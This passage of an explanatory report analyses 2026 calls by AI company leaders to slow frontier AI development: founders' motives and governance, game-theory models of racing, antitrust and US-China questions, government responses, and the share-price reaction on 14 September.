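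Voting rights matter more than the stated purpose because they determine who makes that choice. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, such as shareholder proposals. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but the directors it elects could.

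Public investors could not outvote Anthropic's founders, so it would be hard for the founders to blame shareholders if the company does not slow down. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It could afford a six-week delay, though its computing contracts would make a very long one much harder.

It also means that much depends on the founders' judgement. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not one built for AI safety. Shortly before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check how the trust could be dissolved.

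### Does a trailing company want the leader stopped?

Musk is the clearest example of someone who called for a pause that would have hindered a competitor. He announced xAI less than four months after signing the pause letter. A six-month halt on models stronger than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI, the leader, while xAI could have hired staff, bought chips and trained its first models below that limit. Self-interest fits these facts well, but it explains little about the other signatories, such as Bengio, who had no company in the race.

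Critics said the same of Anthropic in 2026, and it did have a weak summer. Mowshowitz writes that its models compared poorly with OpenAI's for part of the third quarter, and its revenue growth slowed to 45%, from 145% in the quarter before. Amodei published his first essay in that period.

But Amodei asked for more as Anthropic recovered, which suggests that weakness was not his main reason. Ten days after the essay, the company released Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available in late October. At the end of November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit and announced that Anthropic was already observing a shorter one. This evidence is imperfect because Google had meanwhile released Gemini 4 Neon, which it said ranked first on an index of coding agents. Still, Altman had endorsed pacing in September, when OpenAI was doing well, so the call did not come only from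 companies that were behind.

### Was holding back Mythos a real sacrifice?

Amodei says Anthropic lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos in the first half of 2026. This is the largest sacrifice he claims, and if he is right, it is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up something valuable for safety.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, based on the third-quarter total and growth rate. If a general release of Mythos would have increased that by a tenth, Anthropic gave up roughly $1.2 billion in the quarter.

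Nobody outside the company knows whether a tenth is the right figure, or whether the model was ready to sell in February. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter while Mythos was still mostly unavailable, so any loss can't be seen in the totals. Anthropic may also have waited because it lacked the computing power to offer a demanding new model to everyone. According to Vedomosti, it had warned investors about a shortage.

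Anthropic gave up some of its lead in the market during the hold, but not necessarily its lead in building the next model. Its staff could still use the model for research, and by April they had measured how much it could speed up the training of a small model. The hold may even have protected the research lead, because rivals without access to a model cannot copy it by training on its answers.

Anthropic could settle much of this by letting an outside evaluator see dated records showing when training ended, what release date managers had planned before they found the security problem, and how much computing power they had set aside for customers. Until then, the hold is good evidence that Anthropic will delay a product it considers dangerous, but the size of the sacrifice remains the company's own estimate.

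### Do the callers believe what they say?

The employees' behaviour is more convincing than the executives'. An employee who resigns, as Jacob Coxon did in September, gives up a salary and usually any unvested shares, which is a large loss shortly before a record listing. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. Almost a quarter of the July statement's first signatories were anonymous, so they could not have been seeking public credit.

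This makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the danger for marketing. It is weaker evidence of the chief executives' sincerity, because some of those who resigned did so believing their employers were not taking the danger seriously enough.

Anthropic also has a mixed record of keeping its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 protections by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without defining them in the detail it had promised. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

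*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* connects these changes to money. It reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first safety policy in 2023, and $965 billion at its last private funding round before the listing, about 240 times as much. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause as pausing became far more expensive, which is what one would expect if money outweighed principle. But competition and the difficulty of testing models had also increased, and Anthropic gave those as its reasons, so the timing fits both explanations.

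David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that Amodei should not be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks the technology might wipe people out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls his answer the "Race to the Top". He thinks others would build the technology anyway, and that a successful, careful company can push them to be more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices.

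According to this theory, Anthropic does more good when it is ahead, so its founders can sincerely want both safety and profit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the founders' belief that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

A company can use such a theory to justify almost any profitable decision, since a release pays for safety research and a delay improves its reputation. People also tend to believe arguments that benefit them, without intending to deceive. The best test of sincerity is a decision in which safety and profit clearly conflict, such as a long delay that lets a rival overtake. Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial", was a small test of this kind, and the company has not yet faced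 a large one.

### Why motive does not settle the argument

A developer's motives for proposing a slowdown don't determine whether the proposal is right. If AI is close to speeding up its own development, a waiting period would slow that process whether Amodei proposed it out of fear or to hold back Google. But an extra year could be too short to solve alignment even if he is sincere.

His motives matter most where readers have to take his word, as with his estimate of what the Mythos delay cost and his forecast of an internet-wide botnet. They matter much less for his claims about the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated, and about the faster pace of research at Anthropic, which METR measured, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public.

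The same caution applies to his opponents. Zuckerberg runs a company that would have to obey the rules, and Le Pogam sells AI products. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, but Le Pogam's question about who would supervise the regulator still needs an answer.

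## Why do rivals who say they want to slow down keep going?

Developers who sincerely want AI to advance more slowly can still have good reasons to go at full speed. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, shows why.

### A game between two developers

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how good each outcome is for them, with A's payoff first. The payoffs include everything a company cares about, such as profit and safety.

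| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, because it can take customers from B. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

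Now suppose that a company racing alone risks a serious accident, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. If B paces, A now prefers to pace, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B races, A still prefers to race, since 2 is more than 1. Pacing by both companies is now stable, but racing by both is still stable too, so the outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to pace. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, it expects 1 + 2p from pacing and 2 + 0.5p from racing, so pacing is better only if p is above two thirds.

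Much of the dispute over pacing is about which of these games the developers are playing. An executive who thinks accidents are unlikely is in the first game and will race unless someone enforces an agreement. One who fears accidents enough is in the second, and mainly needs reassurance that rivals will slow down too. Amodei's warning about the Hugging Face attack is in effect an argument that developers are playing the second game.

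### How detection and penalties change the game

In the first game, the lone racer gets 4. Suppose the companies agree to pace, an inspector catches a cheat with probability q, and a cheat who is caught loses F. Cheating then brings 4 − qF on average and pacing brings 3, so the companies keep pacing when qF is greater than 1, the gain from cheating undetected. If the penalty is 2, the inspector must catch more than half of cheats. If the inspector catches only one in five, the penalty must be more than 5.

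Embedded evaluators could raise q, because they can see training runs and internal uses of a model that outsiders cannot. Amodei calls them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to pace. They cannot impose fines, but their reports could let a rival respond. If B starts racing as soon as it learns that A has cheated, A's payoff falls from 4 to 2. That penalty of 2 requires no law, and it could make the agreement hold if evaluators were more likely than not to catch cheating. They would have to catch it quickly, since a cheater keeps whatever it gains before its rival reacts. The evaluators now at OpenAI could not do this, because none of them is checking the company's overall pace.

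A legal penalty could do more. Suppose the law punishes a developer for racing even when its rival races too. A's payoff when both race then falls from 2 to 2 − qF, where q is the chance of being caught and F is the fine. If qF is greater than 1, this is less than the 1 that A gets by pacing alone. Pacing is then A's better choice whatever B does, and the companies no longer have to trust each other. But the expected fine has to exceed what a developer gains by racing. If racing alone would bring a developer an extra $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $20 billion.

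### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, e, toward the others. At 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

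When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the result is 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether, because neither team is then willing to risk a disaster to win.

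Surprisingly, knowing a rival's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the first example know each other's capabilities, the stronger one takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This result doesn't show that evaluators should withhold their findings, because the teams in this model choose only once. They can use information about a rival to decide how many precautions to skip, but not to enforce an agreement.

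Fudenberg and Koh (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay with a model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, of two firms that can watch and respond to each other. They found that openness helps. Each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger as long as the best AI model does not get ahead of safety knowledge. Once it does, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

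The result depends on three other quantities. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. The third quantity, λ, is the rate at which disasters occur once models are ahead of safety. In the simplest version λ is constant, and there are three cases:

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
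- If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an unrestrained race is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together. If the danger is smaller than that, racing is worth the risk. The upper limit is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, the leader gains by holding back for a while, even on its own. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that keeps to the safe speed gives up less growth.

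Developers use new AI systems privately before releasing them. In the model, the longer a firm can hide its progress this way, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Pacing lasts in the middle case only if this hidden period is short enough. Letting evaluators see unreleased systems would shorten it.

Nobody can measure λ for real AI systems, so the model cannot show which case the industry is in. It also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

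### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without considering their possible benefits. They judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. A simple agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output, while an agreement to do safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

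A good safety reason might not make the first kind of agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court did not accept that competition itself could be the harm. The case for pacing rests on a similar claim, that competition over speed is dangerous.

Because of this risk, Amodei wanted government mediation or an antitrust waiver. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

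Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that they want triple damages. Their complaint treats the essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. It also cites Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence that the company knew the risk and went ahead.

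The complaint contains no internal documents, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something. The other leaders' replies were vague, which made them weak commitments but may help the companies in court.

The request for an antitrust waiver has met resistance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of an investigation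 may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

Miller and Lehane may well be right about testing and research, but a common speed limit is much riskier, and a narrow waiver might not cover it. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July, which would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

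Legislation would avoid most of the problem. If Congress required a waiting period, developers could each obey the law without agreeing on anything among themselves. Officials would set the limit, which partly answers the fear of a cartel, although the developers would surely lobby them. A company can also take some steps, such as admitting evaluators, without an agreement with rivals.

### Developers who do not join

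A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that choose to join. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Meta kept racing, they would be under pressure to follow Meta. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), dated a week before Amodei's essay, called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

Amodei's answer is regulation, which "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage and, like Le Pogam, objects that the rules would crush new companies. A size threshold would reduce that danger by leaving smaller developers free to catch up. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes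 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Pacing may not require all firms to slow down at once. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader holds back while the follower runs at full speed, as long as the follower also slows when it reaches the frontier. But if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing.

### China and the American lead

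An American law would not bind developers in China. According to The Indian Express, Amodei argues that American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese ones are free to advance. He thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits later.

The argument depends on how long the United States could hold back before China caught up. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a scenario in which the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. The follower can take that long because it copies much of what it knows from the leader, and as the gap closes it has less to copy and must rely on its own research. Gan calculates that for catching up to take 12 months, copying would have to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the follower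 had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

These figures support Amodei's wish to combine a slower pace with chip controls and action against distillation. Chip controls slow a follower's own research, and action against distillation makes copying harder. But the 12 months are an assumption, and nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from copying.

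Gan's model gives less support to the claim that a country should never slow down alone. In the scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. Cooperation makes a larger difference for longer pauses. If the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it, but a 24-month pause by both would reduce the risk to 7%. All these results assume that the first country to finish can also remove the danger in the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

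The form of the slowdown matters too. One rule in the model delays the use of new AI models for research, much like Amodei's waiting period. It lowers the risk from the leader's own systems but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing, because the delay comes late, when AI models are most capable, and gives the follower a chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage. This is a serious objection to a waiting period that applies only in the United States, though it rests on one set of assumed numbers.

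A pause by both countries would need inspections. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from an open race. If a country's cheating is detected in time, it ends up in the race and gets 1 instead of 3.2. A detection probability of about 32% is therefore enough to make cheating unattractive, but at that level a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

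Inspections would also have to improve as the pause went on. Because chips keep accumulating, the time a secret programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 after two years. In the example, the agreement can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact figures. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect data centres, and some scholars consider such risks a major reason arms control is rare.

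Two states might accept limits without much trust in each other if they feared the technology enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence in which the harms can outweigh the benefits even for the winner. The leading state can then pause while it is ahead, but the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls has much more support in Congress than a slowdown does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House back new limits in the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November it issued a rule to close a loophole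 that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

### How governments responded

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Business Today reported that he dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax", and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In the first game, that belief leads to a race, because if winning is all that counts, no payoff from pacing together can match it.

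Chinese state media objected for a different reason. Alberto quotes the newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's proposals on chip exports had given the newspaper some grounds for that suspicion.

Both governments were nevertheless willing to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the reporting channel, which could help keep an accident from becoming a crisis but does not limit what either country may build.

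On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Accord brought in Meta, which had not joined the call for pacing. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump described it as "morally binding". Outside auditors might make cheating easier to detect, but none of these measures limits the speed of development, so a company could race without breaking them.

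Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The most relevant bill for frontier developers was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The original version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, as Amodei wanted, but she had not released the full text by the end of November.

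Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. These requirements would make racing easier to detect, but disclosure alone would not slow it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for laws on the safety of frontier models, and notes some bipartisan support for measures as strong as a ban on superintelligence. But Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, so a law limiting the pace of AI development would need either his consent or many Republican votes.

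## What happened to AI shares on 14 September 2026, and what can be read from it?

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could not trade on it until exchanges opened in Asia on Monday, 14 September. By then Altman and Musk had endorsed it, Trump had played down the danger, and Altman had announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. On Monday, shares in chipmakers and their suppliers fell in Asia, Europe and the United States, while many software shares rose.

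### Closing prices on 14 September

News reports give different falls for the same share, mainly because journalists wrote them at different times of day. The lowest price for the day in Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* is ¥5,678, only 13.2% below Friday's close of ¥6,540. SoftBank closed at ¥5,839, down 10.7%, which the Los Angeles Times rounded to 11%. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) gave 13%, which is closer to the day's low than to the close. American figures vary for the same reason. At their lowest, Nvidia was down 4.3% and Intel 8%, according to Mint's *US market crash*, but both recovered some of the loss by the close.

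The table below uses closing prices. The Korean figures come from The Korea Times' *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (2026). The European figures come from finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien Europa Schluss* (2026) and the Dow Jones market report *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Schwächer*. The American index figures come from finanzen.at's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026).

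IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* gave Nvidia's price during the session as $211.41, down $6.88 from Friday's close, which was therefore $218.29. The Los Angeles Times' price of $210.96 is 3.36% below that close.

| Share or index | Business | Change at the close | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| SoftBank | Part-owner of OpenAI | −10.7% | Mint |
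| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −6.4% | The Korea Times |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips and electronics | −4.1% | The Korea Times |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −6.1% | finanzen.at |
| Infineon | Chips, including those that control electric power | −7.7% | finanzen.at |
| Siemens Energy | Power equipment | −8.0% | *MÄRKTE EUROPA/Schwächer* |
| Nvidia | AI processors | −3.4% | Los Angeles Times |
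| AMD | Processors | −4% | The News International |
| Intel | Processors | −6% | Los Angeles Times |
| Micron | Memory chips | about −5% | The News International |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.9% | finanzen.at |
| Nasdaq Composite | Many technology companies | −0.6% | finanzen.at |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −0.5% | finanzen.at |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | Software companies | +3.3% | finanzen.at |

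Nvidia fell less than many of its suppliers and smaller competitors. Companies that equip factories and data centres fell further, as one would expect if investors were worried about construction several years ahead. In early trading, the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials were down 8% and 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment for data centres, closed down 6.5%. TSMC was an exception, slipping only 1.2%.

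The fall was also narrow. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to The Vindicator's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and the Nasdaq lost only a little over half of Friday's gain.

### Why software and some cloud shares rose

Shares in several software companies rose. The sector had lost value for months because investors feared AI products would take its customers, and slower AI progress would give it more time to adapt. SAP, the German maker of business software, gained 5.1%, and the French design-software company Dassault Systèmes gained 5.0%. ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) reported gains at 10 a.m. in New York of 5.6% for Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, 4.4% for Autodesk and 3% for Adobe. In Tokyo, NEC and Fujitsu, which sell computer services to businesses, were up more than 6% that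 morning, according to finanzen.ch's *Japanese Market Sharply Lower* (2026).

The cloud companies' shares moved in different directions. In early trading, Meta and Amazon were both down more than 1.4%. By late morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was still down 1.6%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since they are the largest companies in the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

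Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that companies that rent out computing power for AI could gain from slower progress, because they could stop adding data centres and keep earning money from the ones they already had. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow rose. The money that cloud companies saved this way would be lost sales for Nvidia and other suppliers.

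### Prices in the days that followed

In Seoul, the decline nearly stopped on Tuesday. Samsung fell 0.2% and SK Hynix 0.4%, according to The Korea Herald's *Stocks extend losing streak to 4th session on external uncertainties* (2026). On Wednesday, SK Hynix rose 4.1% to 1,759,000 won and Samsung rose 2.0% to 253,500 won, according to the newspaper's *Seoul stocks snap 4-day losing streak on chip bargain hunting* (2026). By then, SK Hynix had regained about half of Monday's loss and Samsung a little over two fifths.

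American chip shares recovered faster. During trading on Thursday, 17 September, Intel was up as much as 10%, AMD 7%, Micron 6.5% and Nvidia 3%, according to Mint. These intraday highs suggest that the shares had recovered most of their losses. Intel reached its highest price in more than two months, so it was above its level before the essay. Nvidia was rising for the third day in a row, and if its gains on Tuesday and Wednesday totalled about half a percent, it was also back at its pre-essay price.

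The Nasdaq closed at 26,522.54 on Friday, 18 September, 0.7% higher than a week before. That close is calculated from the point change in STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) for the next trading day, when the index rose another 2.3% to a record. By 22 September, Samsung was at 276,500 won and SK Hynix at 1.84 million won, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market* (2026). Samsung was about 6.5% higher than before the essay, and SK Hynix about 1.5% higher.

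### How an event study separates news from the market

A share that falls on a day of bad news might have fallen anyway. Researchers use an event study to estimate what the share would have done without the news. They begin with the share's daily returns (percentage price changes) over a period before the event, often about a year, and compare these with the returns of the whole market. The line that fits the data best is called the market model:

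expected return = a + b × Rm

Here Rm is the market's return on a given day. The number b, known as beta, measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If b is 2, the share tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. The number a is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and it is normally close to zero. The abnormal return, AR, is the actual return, R, minus the expected one:

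AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

On 14 September Nvidia's return was −3.36%. The S&P 500 fell 37 points to 7,619.98, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026), a return of −0.48%. Suppose that a is zero and b is 2. This value of b is an assumption, chosen because the shares of a fast-growing chip company usually swing more than the market. The calculation is then:

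AR = −3.36% − (2 × −0.48%) = −2.4%

With b equal to 1, the abnormal return would be −2.9%. The choice makes little difference because the market barely moved.

A bigger problem is that Nvidia is so large that its fall pulled the S&P 500 down too, so part of the effect of the news appears in the model as an ordinary market movement. If Nvidia made up 7% of the index, for example, the other companies together fell only about 0.27%. Measured against them, with b still equal to 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −2.8%.

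#### Was the fall unusual?

Even an abnormal return of −2.4% may be normal for a volatile share. The usual test divides it by σ, the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns in the period before the event, which measures how much they typically vary:

t = AR / σ

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if t is below −1.96 or above 1.96. If abnormal returns follow a bell curve, chance alone produces such a value on about one day in twenty.

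Nvidia's fall passes this test only if σ is less than about 1.2%. If σ is 2%, which is plausible for such a share, t is −1.2, and Nvidia would have an abnormal return at least this large, in either direction, on nearly one ordinary day in four. Nvidia's price alone is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

The evidence from the chip sector is stronger. With the same assumption about b, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had an abnormal return of −4.9%, which is significant as long as σ is below 2.5%. But chip companies' shares tend to move together, so one piece of news or one large group of sellers can push them all down at once, and each company's fall is therefore not a separate confirmation.

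Korean shares were very volatile that summer, which makes Monday's losses there less remarkable. An index of expected volatility for the Korean market stood at an annualised 44% on 22 September, after peaking at 95% earlier in the year. Dividing 44% by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2.8%. The KOSPI, the main Korean share index, fell 3.26% on 14 September, about 1.2 times that typical move.

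Samsung's shares had fallen by more than twice as much three weeks earlier. They lost 8.7% on 24 August because the company's plan for dividends and other payments to shareholders disappointed investors, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI plunges more than 3% as Samsung, SK hynix shares tumble* (2026). The KOSPI lost 3.1% that day, almost as much as on 14 September.

#### Adding up several days

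Investors may take several days to absorb news, or may overreact and then correct themselves. Researchers therefore add up the abnormal returns over a window of days to get the cumulative abnormal return. The table shows this sum for SK Hynix, with the KOSPI as the market and assuming that a is 0 and b is 1.

| Date | SK Hynix | KOSPI | Abnormal return | Cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
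| 14 September | −6.35% | −3.26% | −3.09% | −3.09% |
| 15 September | −0.41% | −0.85% | +0.44% | −2.65% |
| 16 September | +4.08% | +1.37% | +2.71% | +0.06% |

By this measure the effect on SK Hynix had disappeared by Wednesday. Its price was still about 3% below Friday's close, but so was the KOSPI. However, SK Hynix and Samsung have so much weight in the KOSPI that they largely determine its movements, so this comparison could hide a remaining effect. On Wednesday, for example, the index rose although nearly twice as many Korean shares fell as rose. An index without chip companies would be a better comparison.

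A longer window also includes more unrelated news, so a cumulative return has to be larger to be significant. If the abnormal returns on different days are independent, their cumulative standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. With a daily standard deviation of 2%, a one-day abnormal return has to exceed 3.9% in either direction to be significant, and a three-day return has to exceed 6.8%.

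### What else happened that weekend?

An event study removes the market's usual influence on share prices, but it cannot separate the effects of pieces of news that reach investors at the same time. Several pieces of news reached investors between Friday evening and Monday.

#### OpenAI's postponed share sale

In an interview that Fortune published on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reports him saying that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI was now expected to list in 2027.

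The timing of OpenAI's listing was very important for SoftBank, which has invested tens of billions of dollars in the company, partly with borrowed money, and had arranged a $10 billion loan linked to its stake. A listing would give SoftBank's shares in OpenAI a public price and make them easier to sell. A delay would leave SoftBank with its debts and a longer wait for that source of cash.

SoftBank's shares also fell sharply in June, on a report that the listing might be delayed. They lost 12.53% on 26 June, according to Fujita's *Japan's Nikkei ends 4% lower as SoftBank tanks*, though no developer had called for a slowdown that day. Tokyo's broad Topix index fell 1.32%, so SoftBank did 11.2 percentage points worse than the market. On 14 September the Topix rose 0.74%, according to Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026), and SoftBank did 11.5 points worse. News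 about the listing could therefore explain the whole September fall.

The delay probably does not explain the whole fall, because it was less of a surprise the second time. SoftBank's shares had also risen about 22% in the week before the essay, according to *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026), so some investors may have used the news to take profits. Nobody can tell from the share price how much each factor contributed.

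The listing news may have hurt chip shares too. In June, the memory maker Kioxia fell 11.2% and Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, fell 9.6%. Shuutarou Yasuda of Tokai Tokyo Intelligence Laboratory said then that investors wondered whether the listing delay was a sign of trouble in the whole industry. A steep fall in Seoul also hurt Japanese shares that day, so OpenAI was not the only cause of the June losses. But the losses were large enough that some of September's fall in chip shares may have come from Altman's interview rather than the calls for a slowdown.

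#### Interest rates and oil

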